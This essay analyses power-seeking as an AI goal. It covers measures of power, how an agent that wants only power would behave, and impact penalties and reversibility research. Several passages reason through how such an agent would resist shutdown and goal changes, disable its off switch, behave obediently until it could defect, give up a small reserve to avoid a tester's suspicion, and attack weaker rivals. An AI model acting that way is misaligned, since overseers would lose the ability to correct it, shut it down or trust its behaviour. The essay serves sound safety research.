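Even with that assumption, many choices remain unranked. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of all agents with random goals. In a five-outcome version of his example, an agent chooses between two machines. The veto machine lets the agent rule out one outcome and then picks one of the other four at random. The boost machine lets the agent choose one outcome, then gives that outcome a 3/7 chance and each of the others a 1/7 chance.

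| The agent's goal | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0 and the rest are worth 1 | 1 | 0.86 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Each outcome has an independent, uniform value | 0.58 on average | 0.60 on average |

An agent that is easy to please wants to prevent the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Under both kinds of goal, any of the five outcomes could be the exception, so even an observer with no bias towards particular outcomes can't say which machine gives more power. A uniform distribution narrowly favours the boost, but only because it includes an assumption about how widely an agent's likes and dislikes vary.

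Because such choices remain unranked, Tarsney thinks the convergence thesis, though partly true, may predict little. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Whatever its goal, an agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would have at least as much expected utility as it would in any other situation. Such an opportunity would tempt most agents unless seeking it would greatly set back their goals or they already expected to do very well without it.

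One person can have absolute power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. If several friends order a pizza and each would go along with anyone's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. But when people want different toppings and won't give way, one person can be sure of getting their choice only if the others can't block it.

### Can anyone leave the goals out?

Power can be measured by the goals it would serve, but only to a small extent. If one situation offers everything that another does and more, it gives at least as much power under any distribution of goals. By this test, other things being equal, an agent with a key has more power than one without it. But the test isn't enough to guide an agent through ordinary life, where an hour or a litre of fuel used for one purpose can't be used for another. An agent that maximised power would constantly have to compare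 such cases, and any complete comparison gives more weight to some goals than to others.

Treating all outcomes alike isn't neutral, because the result depends on what counts as an outcome. With one outcome in the closed room and four beyond the hall, the best outcome lies beyond the hall with probability 4/5. If the closed room's eight tiles count as eight outcomes, the best outcome lies in the closed room with probability 2/3. The building is the same in both cases, but in the second someone has decided that a goal might be about which tile an agent stands on.

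This weakens one attraction of power as a final goal, which is that it seems to spare a designer from deciding what is worth wanting. But the designer doesn't have to decide everything. Parents can save for a child's education without knowing whether she will become a nurse or a violinist, because many guesses about her future would lead them to much the same choices. A rough list of plausible goals is easier to write than a single correct goal, and a mistake in it may do less harm, because the agent keeps some ability to serve the other goals on the list.

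The list still involves moral choices. Under a uniform distribution, the goal of causing as much suffering as possible counts as much as the goal of curing a disease, and the agent would preserve its ability to do either. Removing the first goal is a value judgement, and so is giving extra weight to goals that people actually have. Designers also have to choose which goals to count, and by how much, when they build impact penalties that protect an agent's ability to pursue side goals, or measure human power by the goals people might want to achieve.

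## What would an agent that wanted only power do?

Suppose a designer makes the choices about goals and outcomes needed to define a measure of power, then makes that measure an agent's only final goal. For a long time the agent would gather resources much as other capable agents do. Its behaviour would become strange only once those agents began to use what they had gathered.

### A hundred units and ten years

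Suppose an agent starts with 100 units of resources. Each year it can spend any amount on something worthwhile, such as hospitals, and it invests the rest at a 10% return. For simplicity, its power is the amount it holds. If it spends nothing for ten years, it has 100 × 1.1¹⁰, or about 259 units.

| What the agent values | What it does | Spent on hospitals | Held at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Invests, then spends everything on the last day | 259 | 0 |
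| Hospitals, worth 20% less for each year of delay | Spends everything at once | 100 | 0 |
| Power on the last day | Invests and never spends | 0 | 259 |
| Power in every year, worth 20% less for each year of delay | Invests and never spends | 0 | 259 |
| Power on the last day, plus 2 points per unit spent | Invests, then spends everything on the last day | 259 | 0 |

The agent that wants power makes the same choices as the patient hospital builder until the last day, when the builder builds hospitals and the power agent keeps its 259 units. For the power agent, spending a unit on hospitals only loses that unit and everything it would have earned.

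Discounting makes the hospital builder spend sooner, because a year's wait turns one unit into only 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 units' worth of hospitals. It doesn't make the power agent spend, because impatience gives it no reason to want a hospital. With a finite horizon, the power agent has no further use for its resources after the last day, so it wouldn't mind giving them away, but it wouldn't gain anything by doing so.

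Giving the agent credit for using power changes what it does if the credit is large enough. Suppose the agent operates indefinitely, gets one point a year for each unit of power it holds, and discounts future points by 20% a year. If unspent power grows by 10% a year, each year's points are worth 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 times the previous year's. A unit that the agent never spends is therefore worth 1 + 0.88 + 0.88² and so on, or about 8.3 points. If spending earns more than that per unit, the agent spends everything immediately. With a discount of 10%, the threshold rises to 100 points.

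The designer also has to say which uses of power earn credit. If all of them do, as under the maximum occupancy principle, the agent can earn credit for pointless activity, such as digging holes and filling them in again. If only worthwhile uses count, the designer has to decide what is worthwhile, and so gives the agent an ordinary final goal.

A defender could reply that ordinary agents also put things off. In a puzzle reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), the philosopher John Pollock asks when to drink a wine that keeps improving for ever. Every day is too early, so a drinker who always waits for the wine to improve never drinks it. The hospital builder faces the same problem if it is patient and has no last day. Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *infinite time* describes one way to solve it, which is to choose a satisfactory amount and accept any plan that produces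 at least that much. Never drinking the wine then counts as a failure. But the drinker who waits for ever fails by her own standard, whereas an agent that wants only power and never spends it achieves its goal. Settling for a satisfactory amount of power would let the agent spend the surplus, but would give it no reason to.

The economist John Maynard Keynes made a similar complaint about people. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he called the love of money as a possession "a somewhat disgusting morbidity", and expected people to admit this once accumulating wealth no longer mattered as much to society. He also described a man who doesn't love his cat, only its kittens, and then only the kittens' kittens.

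An agent that wanted only power would still spend resources on anything that let it do more later. It would build a hospital if healthier workers added more to its power than building the hospital used up. But it would close the hospital when robots could do the workers' jobs with fewer resources.

### Building such an agent by accident

A designer might give an agent a final goal like power without meaning to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an AI assistant that learns what Alice likes by watching her choose. She picks vegetables over ice cream for her health, and the assistant may conclude that she enjoys vegetables. Common methods of learning from human choices make this mistake because they treat each choice as evidence of what a person enjoys now and ignore what she expects it to lead to. An assistant that watched people save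 money could similarly conclude that they value savings as an end in itself.

Marklund and colleagues show how much damage this can do in a world with three states. The agent starts in a common state that takes a long time to leave. It then passes through an instrumental state, where it gets −1 point, and reaches the goal, which gives a large reward and sends it back to the start. Suppose leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average and the goal gives 100 points. Repeating this cycle earns 99 points every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward gives the instrumental state 5 points instead of −1. Under the learned reward, the cycle earns 1.03 points per step, but staying in the instrumental state earns 5. The agent therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

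They prove that even a slight confusion of means and ends has this effect in their example, if the goal is rewarding enough and the wait is long enough. They have no general theorem for more realistic worlds. But power fits the pattern fairly well, since an agent can stay powerful indefinitely, while many things worth doing with power end quickly.

### When one agent's gain is another's loss

Whether a power-seeking agent threatens others depends partly on what kind of power it seeks. *Power seeking*, an essay on instrumental convergence, distinguishes between control over shared resources, robustness to future challenges, and usefulness for many possible goals. Control over shared resources most directly leaves less for others. If one agent owns the only well, for example, no one else can own it. But a robot that learns to repair its own arm becomes more robust without taking anything from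 anyone.

Trade can increase the power of both sides. Suppose two agents each work 12 hours, and a useful machine needs one motor and one battery. The first agent takes an hour to make a motor and three hours to make a battery, while the second takes three hours for a motor and one for a battery. Working alone, each can build three machines. If the first makes 12 motors, the second makes 12 batteries and they swap half, each can build six. Two agents that cared only about their own power would both accept this deal.

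The old objection that destroying all rivals would also count as a goal still needs an answer. The usual reply is that fighting uses up resources. Suppose the agent holds 100 units and a rival holds 50. A war would use up 40 of the agent's units and destroy half of the rival's. The agent has an 80% chance of winning and taking the rival's remaining 25 units, but if it loses, it loses everything. After a war, it would therefore hold an average of 0.8 × (100 − 40 + 25) = 68 units. If it stays at peace, it keeps its 100 units, and trade might raise that to 110.

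This reply works only between rivals of roughly similar strength. Suppose the agent has grown to 10,000 units while the rival still has 50, and the agent is certain to win a war but would lose 5 units in it. Attacking now gains the agent 20 units, so the rival is safe only if it is worth more than that as a trading partner. The rival might also be dangerous to leave alone, for instance if it could build a competing AI. People negotiating with a much more capable machine would be in the small rival's position.

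The reply also assumes that power means the total amount an agent can do. If the designer instead measures power as a share of everyone's power, the agent has a reason to fight the first war. It begins with 100 of the 150 units, or 67%. Trade that makes both sides 10% richer leaves that share unchanged, but the war gives the agent an 80% chance of having everything, for an expected share of 80%. An agent that wanted the largest share would accept being poorer to have no rivals.

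Even an agent that measures power by its own abilities has some reason to want control over others, because they can get in its way. But using that control can reduce its options. For example, an agent that traps a rival in a dead-end corridor by standing at the entrance can't leave without letting the rival out. It may prefer to keep the ability to block the corridor without using it, though the rival could then still be trapped later.

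### The off switch

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that survival may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with its goals taken together, which is much the same point Thorstad made about money. For example, a robot that wanted to finish a bridge but cared even more about obeying its owner would stop when told to.

An agent that wants only power has no such second goal, and shutdown removes nearly all its options by almost any measure. Turner and colleagues had to limit their argument to *most* reward functions because some goals are best met by shutting down. Turner (2022) later extended the results to a wide range of imperfect decision-makers in a thesis, and concluded that an agent would very probably resist correction because most possible goals conflict with human ones. If power is the final goal, the conclusion no longer depends on how many possible goals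 lead an agent to resist. The main exception is an agent whose measure of power is based on goals that shutdown would serve.

An agent with a task can also finish it. A robot that has delivered its parcel loses nothing if someone turns it off, but the power agent always has something to lose. If it holds 100 units of power and expects a 10% chance of being switched off for good, it will give up as many as 10 units to remove the risk.

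An agent that wanted only power might still be obedient for a long time. Suppose that an attempt to disable its off switch has a 30% chance of success, and that its operators will certainly shut it down if the attempt fails. If leaving the switch alone gives it a 90% chance of survival, it has no reason to act until its chance of success rises above 90%. Good behaviour while the agent is weak is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave later. The designer could shorten the agent's planning horizon so that it doesn't care about a shutdown planned for next week, but it would then also neglect any work that takes longer than a week to produce a benefit.

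Like the paperclip maximiser, the power agent would resist a change of goal. In the ten-year example, suppose an engineer offers to make it care about hospitals. After the change, it would keep its resources and invest as before, but it would spend 259 units on the last day. A power agent that looks ten years ahead therefore has a reason to refuse. It would be particularly hard to correct, because any goal that gave it something to spend its power on would count as a threat.

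### A curious machine

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that a drive to reduce uncertainty and keep its options open could lead an AI to seek power even without being told to. They start from AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which no real computer could run. AIXI considers every world that a computer program could describe, weighs each by how well it fits the evidence and how simple it is, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. A later version, Self-AIXI, predicts its own behaviour instead of searching exhaustively for a plan, and improves those predictions through experience.

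Hayashi and Takahashi add a term to Self-AIXI that measures the gap between its predicted behaviour and the best possible behaviour. They then show that the same gap appears in a formula for empowerment:

variational empowerment = empowerment − gap.

*Variational empowerment* is an estimate of empowerment that an agent can calculate with an approximate model. As the agent learns, the estimate rises and the gap between it and the agent's true empowerment shrinks to zero. The paper concludes that an agent learning to act optimally also maximises its empowerment, and that power-seeking can therefore be a drive in its own right as well as a means to reward. In its example, an agent chooses between a region where it would have a lot of control and one where it would have little. If both offer the same short-term reward, an agent that considers only that reward has no preference, while one that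 wants empowerment chooses the region with more control.

The formula doesn't establish this conclusion. Closing the gap makes the estimate more accurate, but it doesn't move the agent to a place where it has more control. An agent in the closed room from the two-door example has zero empowerment. If it predicts its own behaviour perfectly, the gap is also zero, and its variational empowerment reaches its maximum for that room, which is still zero. The agent in the two-region example prefers control because Hayashi and Takahashi assume that it wants empowerment.

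The paper's appendix weakens the argument further. When the best policy always picks a single action, the added term can drop out of the agent's decision, and in any case it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In the long run, the agent acts like AIXI, which seeks power only to the extent that it brings reward. The paper reports no experiments, and it assumes that the true world is among those the agent considers, that computing time and memory are unlimited, and that the agent can approximate empowerment.

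Their derivation is less convincing than their practical warning that even an AI scientist pursuing truth out of pure curiosity could come into conflict with people over control. Such a machine would want telescopes, energy and computers, and it wouldn't want anyone to switch it off during an experiment. It would want all of these as means to knowledge, so the danger doesn't depend on the machine wanting power for its own sake.

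### Three ways to end up with power

The AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes between AIs that seek power as a means to other goals, AIs that seek it for its own sake, and AIs that gain it without aiming at it. The curious scientist is an AI of the first kind. A trading program that made a fortune without understanding its effect on society would have gained power without aiming at it, as would a system to which people handed over more and more decisions.

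An agent that wants power for its own sake doesn't have to work out that power would be useful. An agent that seeks power as a means does, and it also needs a goal large enough to benefit from power. Ngo suggests that an agent whose training always rewarded it for gathering resources might adopt the goal of amassing as many as possible. Human ambition may have a similar origin, since evolution seems to have given people a direct desire for influence without requiring them to plan centuries ahead.

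Alexander Turner, who led the work on POWER, makes a related case in *Intrinsic power seeking*, written under the name TurnTrout. People will train AI systems to complete tasks reliably, and many tasks involve gaining some power, such as money or access to a computer. Training will then reinforce whatever led the system to gain that power. Turner thinks there is a decent chance that the system ends up seeking power for itself and not only for its user.

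The writer gwern replied that he couldn't see how this differed from ordinary instrumental drives. He argued that an agent that keeps some savings or buys a little spare computing capacity is being prudent, like someone who buys insurance, even if it can't say what the reserve is for. And at some level, he said, every agent simply acts, as a muscle contracts. TurnTrout answered that he was attributing the desire to the agent as a whole, and that the circuits that produce it have no desires of their own.

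gwern is right that the two kinds of agent would be hard to tell apart while they worked. They differ when the reserve stops being useful. If someone convinces a prudent agent that its task is finished and that no other task will follow, it has no reason to hold on to its savings. An agent that wants power for its own sake will keep them. A tester could look for this difference, although a clever agent might give up a small reserve to avoid suspicion.

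### What would be left?

An agent that wanted only power, and fully succeeded in getting it, would use what it owned only to acquire more or to protect what it had. Over a long enough horizon, it might regard even sunlight as waste, because the Sun turns about four million tonnes of matter into energy every second and nearly all of that energy escapes into space. An agent able to dim the Sun and store its fuel would keep more options open by doing so, regardless of what happened to the people who depended on sunlight.

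Defenders answer that such a future would still be much richer than one full of paperclips. The agent would need science, engineering and a deep understanding of the world, and it would have to keep adapting if it had rivals. It might also be conscious, if any mind that can model itself is conscious. One defender of universal instrumental values expects agents with those values to preserve some humans for the historical record.

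Some of this is plausible. A power-seeking agent would almost certainly have a lot of knowledge, because knowledge is so useful. But nobody knows whether consciousness comes with intelligence, and joy and kindness to the weak are even less closely connected to power. The agent would keep each of these only while it was the most efficient way to gain some ability. For example, if the agent needed a historical record of people, it could keep detailed scans instead of living people if the scans took up less room.

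Another defence is that an agent might acquire richer goals as it gathered the means to pursue them, just as a child who practises the piano to please her parents may end up loving music. This is a reason for optimism about agents whose goals can grow. But an agent determined to keep power as its only final goal would try to prevent such growth, because it would eventually use some of its resources to pursue the new goals.

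The best thing about the resources the power agent would accumulate is that other agents could still use them. If it ever lost control, whoever took over would get energy, machines and knowledge, rather than the paperclips a paperclip maximiser would leave behind.

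## Can keeping options open restrain an agent instead of driving it?

An agent that wants only power keeps its options open forever, because it wants them for their own sake. People usually keep options open only because they don't yet know which is best and expect to find out. AI researchers have tried to build some of this caution into machines by giving an agent an ordinary task and adding an impact penalty for changing what it could achieve afterwards.

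### A forest that can wait

The economists Arrow and Fisher studied irreversible decisions whose consequences become clearer with time in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Suppose a landowner can clear a forest now or wait. Cleared land earns 4 points in each of two periods. The standing forest earns nothing in the first period. In the second, it is worth 14 if it contains a rare medicinal plant and 0 if it doesn't, with equal odds. A survey between the periods will show whether the plant is there.

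| Plan | Value if the plant is there | Value if it isn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the forest now | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Keep the forest whatever the survey finds | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| Wait for the survey, then decide | 14 | 4 | 9 |

An owner who forgot about the survey would clear the forest, because clearing is worth 8 and leaving it standing would seem to be worth only 7. The survey raises the value of leaving it standing to 9, so an owner who remembered it would wait. This 2-point increase is called the *quasi-option value*. Kreps's diner values a long menu for the same reason.

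According to the OECD, quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If no survey were coming, or if a cleared forest grew back overnight, the owner would gain nothing by waiting. The OECD adds that spending can also be irreversible, as when money goes into a fishing fleet that has no other use. An owner who had to build an expensive fence to protect the forest would also be spending money that couldn't be recovered.

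Quasi-option value differs from the value of the information itself, as Hanemann (1989) shows in *Information and the concept of option value*, though the two are easy to confuse. In the example, the survey raises the value of the best plan from 8 to 9, so it is worth 1 point to the owner, although the quasi-option value is 2. The argument assumes that the news arrives whether or not anyone clears the land, which Hanemann (1985) calls "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*. If nobody but loggers would ever find the plant, clearing one corner might teach the owner more than waiting.

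Once the survey is in, the owner has no further reason to wait.

### Humanity's options

Bostrom (2012) applies similar reasoning to humanity as a whole in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. People may be confused about what is valuable and unable even to imagine the best futures. He pictures a reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, the future they chose might turn out to be badly flawed. He therefore sees great option value in preserving, and if possible improving, humanity's ability to recognise value and steer towards it.

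Bostrom wants humanity to gain power, through better technology, more resources and a greater ability to solve problems that need global coordination, but he also wants it to have sounder judgement and values that don't become corrupted along the way. Gaining technology too early could be fatal if it let many individuals cause destruction that nobody could defend against. He also counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity survives but never develops mature technology, or develops it and fails to put it to good use. By that standard, a civilisation that kept its options open for ever without using them would have failed.

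The value of an option also depends on who will hold it. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who argue that most of the expected future harm comes from scenarios in which indifferent or malicious agents are in control. Such agents would choose worse than people could now. Similarly, waiting for the survey is pointless if the forest will soon pass to a timber company that ignores surveys.

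Bostrom concludes that people who want to help humanity as a whole should usually try to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond existential risk*, object that this treats most futures as either nearly worthless or nearly ideal. They think people can also influence the long-term future by affecting which values, institutions and distributions of power become locked in. *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that events in our lifetimes are fairly likely to make such lasting differences possible.

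Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests several ways to keep civilisation's options open. One is to prevent autocracy, for example by requiring AI systems to refuse to help with coups. Another is to delay claims on resources in space. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that seized much of it could outgrow all the others. New laws and institutions could also come with expiry dates. Thomas Jefferson thought that every law naturally expired after 19 years, and other countries were more willing to join the United States in the satellite organisation Intelsat because it began under interim agreements. Governments could also try to slow down an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, to give people more time for many decisions at once.

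Forethought expects many of its ideas to prove misguided, and some of them conflict. For example, a country with a secure lead in AI could slow down without losing it, but a single dominant country might become an autocracy and close off everyone else's options.

### Counting the places an agent can still reach

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tested several impact penalties in grid worlds, small simulated rooms where an agent moves one square at a time. The simplest penalizes the agent when it can't return to an earlier state. But the penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. In the world with two doors, the agent would get the same penalty for going to the hall as for going to the closed room, since it can't return from either.

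Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a penalty that grows with the amount of damage:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0), summed over all states *x*.

Here *s* is the agent's current state, *s*′ is a baseline state for comparison, and |*S*| is the number of states. *R*(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. In a world without chance, it is γᴺ if getting there takes *N* steps. Without discounting, it is 1 if the agent can reach *x* and 0 otherwise. The agent then maximises its task reward minus β × *d*, where β sets the weight of the penalty.

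Suppose the agent at the two doors can also stand still, and that standing still is the baseline. Without discounting, entering the closed room puts six of the seven places out of reach, for a penalty of 6/7, or 0.86. Entering the hall puts only the start and the closed room out of reach, for a penalty of 2/7, or 0.29. Since both moves are penalized and standing still is not, an agent with no task stays where it is.

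The team tested this difference with a box that blocked the way to a goal. Taking the shortest route meant pushing the box irreversibly into a corner, while a slightly longer route left it movable. On a scale from 0 for the unsafe behaviour to 1 for the best, agents with the simple penalty scored 0, and agents with relative reachability scored close to 1.

### Compared with what?

The baseline matters as much as the formula. An obvious choice is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it.

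The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had never done anything. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves the dish alone. But in another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off the belt before it reached the end and broke. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent was penalized for as long as the vase stayed whole. With discounted relative reachability, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and then put the vase back to break.

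The *stepwise inaction baseline* compares each action only with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase and has no reason to undo the rescue. However, putting a vase on the belt does no immediate damage, and by the time the vase breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage, so the agent isn't penalized for it. The researchers therefore also simulate what would follow if the agent did nothing from then on, once with the action and once without it.

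### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed *attainable utility preservation*, which compares how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals instead of which states it could reach. Their formulas are

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|, summed over the auxiliary goals *i*,

new reward = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × penalty(*s*, *a*) / scale(*s*).

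*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the largest total discounted reward the agent could earn on goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. *R* is the reward for the actual task, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The scale is usually the total the agent could earn on all the auxiliary goals if it did nothing.

Krakovna and colleagues write the penalty as an average over the auxiliary goals. Suppose a robot can gain 0.3 on its task by taking a shortcut that breaks a vase. One auxiliary goal is to arrange flowers in the vase, and breaking the vase lowers that goal's attainable value from 0.9 to 0. The other is to sweep the floor, and its value doesn't change. The average penalty is (0.9 + 0) / 2 = 0.45. If the penalty has the same weight as the task reward, the shortcut's net value is 0.3 − 0.45 = −0.15, so the robot leaves the vase alone. If the penalty had less than two thirds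 of the task reward's weight, the robot would break the vase.

The choice of auxiliary goals matters too. With 19 goals like sweeping the floor and one that needed the vase, the average penalty would be only 0.045, and the robot would take the shortcut. But Turner and colleagues found that the goals don't have to resemble anything people want. They made each goal by giving every state of the world a random reward, and five such goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour in a grid world. Pushing a crate into a corner, for example, rules out every state in which the crate is somewhere else, and most random goals give a high reward to at least some of those states.

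The team compared several penalties in five grid worlds:

| Agent | Avoids trapping a crate | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves the off switch alone | Doesn't undo a rescue | Doesn't block a moving pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
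| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, gains and losses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains. Those two design choices therefore seem to matter more than the difference between reaching states and pursuing goals, at least in worlds this small.

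### Why penalise gains?

Penalising an agent for gaining capability as well as for losing it can stop it from disabling its off switch. Suppose the operators will switch the robot off unless it disables the switch. If it does nothing, the attainable value of both auxiliary goals falls to 0. If it disables the switch, the values are 0.9 and 0.7. A penalty on losses alone is zero, because disabling the switch loses nothing compared with being off, so a task worth 0.3 is reason enough to do it. A penalty on any change averages 0.8, which outweighs the task, so the robot accepts shutdown.

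The same penalty applies to gathering resources. If stealing money would raise both attainable values from 0.4 to 0.8, the robot receives a penalty of 0.4 for the theft. An agent with power as its final goal would count the same change as success. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), treats the method as part of the wider problem of keeping AI from seeking power.

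The penalty works only if the agent looks far enough ahead. In the experiment, the robot had two steps to disable the switch. Suppose the only auxiliary goal earns 1 point for every step the robot stays on, and γ is 0.996. Disabling the switch at once is worth 250 points. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the robot could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is the difference, 1 point, even though the robot would be switched off and earn nothing if it kept waiting. A version that made only this one-step comparison disabled the switch. The version that passed looked further ahead, to what would happen if the robot went on doing nothing.

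Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains in ability can hold an agent back from making desirable changes. For example, a robot that cleared a blocked road would make many goals easier to achieve, and it would be penalised for each one.

### Rewarding possible future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the reason side effects matter, which is that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. They replace the penalty with a bonus for being able to do an unknown next task:

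bonus(*s*) = β *D*(*s*) Σ *F*(*i*) *V*ᵢ(*s*), summed over possible tasks *i*.

*F*(*i*) is the probability of task *i*, and each task is to reach a particular state. *V*ᵢ(*s*) is the expected value of γᴺ, where *N* is the number of steps the task would take from state *s*. *D*(*s*) is 1 − γ until the current task is over and 1 once it is. β again sets the weight.

On its own, this bonus makes the agent take the customer's sushi, since some possible tasks involve sushi. The researchers therefore imagine a second agent that has done nothing since the start, and give credit for a task only when both agents have completed it. In a world without chance, if the real agent needs 3 steps and the idle one needs 10, the credit is γ¹⁰. If the customer would have eaten the sushi, the idle agent can never reach it, so the real agent earns nothing by taking it.

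With this filter, the agent caused no side effects in the sushi, vase and box worlds. In a puzzle with two coins and two boxes, an agent rewarded for reversibility trapped both boxes, because collecting a coin was already irreversible and trapping the boxes didn't reduce its bonus any further. The agent with the future-task bonus went around the boxes. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory. An agent that used a neural network to approximate it caused an average of 1.04 side effects per run, compared with 3 for an agent with no bonus.

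In a deterministic environment, the filtered bonus gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. It therefore discourages the agent from losing options but not from gaining power.

The 2020 paper also gives an example that counts against the stepwise baseline. A robot has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise penalty counts that damage when the robot opens the door, whether or not the robot closes the door afterwards. Once the robot is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so the penalty gives it no reason to go back and close the door. A penalty that compares the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had never acted does give it a reason, because the vase would have been safe.

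But that baseline also led an agent to put a rescued vase back on the belt. Closing the door and undoing the rescue both bring the world closer to how it would have been without the agent. People want the agent to close the door but not to undo the rescue because they want the vase to survive in both cases, and no baseline contains that information.

### From grid worlds to language models

Since 2025, researchers have combined these penalties with other safeguards. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five objectives in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. The low-impact objective uses a version of attainable utility preservation for agents that can't observe the whole world, and compares what the agent believes about its auxiliary goals before and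 after it acts. A large enough task reward can always outweigh an ordinary penalty, and ranking the objectives prevents this. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the penalty to language-model agents by replacing the attainable values, which are hard to compute, with scores from several overseers. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only losses, so it no longer protects against power-seeking.

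Other recent papers deal more directly with whether an agent's action can be undone. *POLAR* (2026) scores each use of a software tool before it runs. An action scores highest if it has an exact inverse, lower if someone can only partly make up for it, and zero if it has effects outside the system. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that a better model can't remove the downside of irreversible steps, so designers should build tools whose effects people can reverse.

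Current agents show little of this caution by default. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tested agents with faults that left them unsure whether an action had gone through. In 23% of these runs, Claude Opus 5.5 repeated an action that had already worked, and the agents were no more careful with irreversible actions such as sending an email. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) provides some evidence the other way. In one of its tests, four of 13 agents went ahead 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible.

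Undoing an action can itself do damage. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, had an agent edit a file and then restored a saved copy. This returned the file to its original state but erased work that someone else had added in the meantime. In a database, deleting a table the agent had created could also erase a row that someone had added later. Both reversals would get a perfect score on any measure that compares the result with the starting state. And nobody can take back a message once people have read it.

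### When caution is wrong

A rule against irreversible acts would forbid some that are right, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. Krakovna and colleagues answer that an agent that is only penalized for such acts will still make the omelette if the reward is large enough. This works if the designer has set the reward and the weight of the penalty well. But researchers proposed these penalties because designers often get rewards wrong, and an agent with far too large a reward for omelettes would accept almost any damage to make one.

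Doing nothing isn't always safe either. Suppose a fire will destroy a house unless a robot puts it out. The attainable value of both auxiliary goals stays at 0.9 if the house survives and falls to 0 if it burns down. The stepwise penalty is 0.9 for putting out the fire and 0 for doing nothing. Someone who wanted to preserve options would put out the fire, but the penalty discourages this because it measures how far the agent changes what would have happened, even if that was the loss of nearly every option.

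Comparing an agent's actions with a bad default can also hide damage. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car counts as no damage. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but nobody has found a way to define one that suits every task. An agent can also lose options merely by reading something, and *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) studies situations in which this prevents it from making a change it needs to make.

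Civilisations can also lose out by delaying. Forethought and finm (2026) point out in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* that some deals are possible only while people are uncertain. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy before lightning strikes, but not afterwards. Similarly, rival countries that don't know which of them will lead in advanced AI might agree now to share the benefits. The eventual winner would have less reason to agree later, so waiting to learn more would close the most valuable option.

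Finally, an agent that tried to preserve everything would do almost no useful work. In the grid worlds of Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal ended the run, after which the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The scaled penalty for finishing therefore equaled its weight, λ, and finishing the task earned 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finished. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. That is sensible in a simulation, where people can see every side effect and start again, but in the real world the first sign that the weight is too low might be irreparable damage.

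The penalties also measure what the agent could still achieve. If a robot has its own key, locking a person out of the house leaves the robot's attainable values almost unchanged.

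## Should an AI maximise human power instead of its own?

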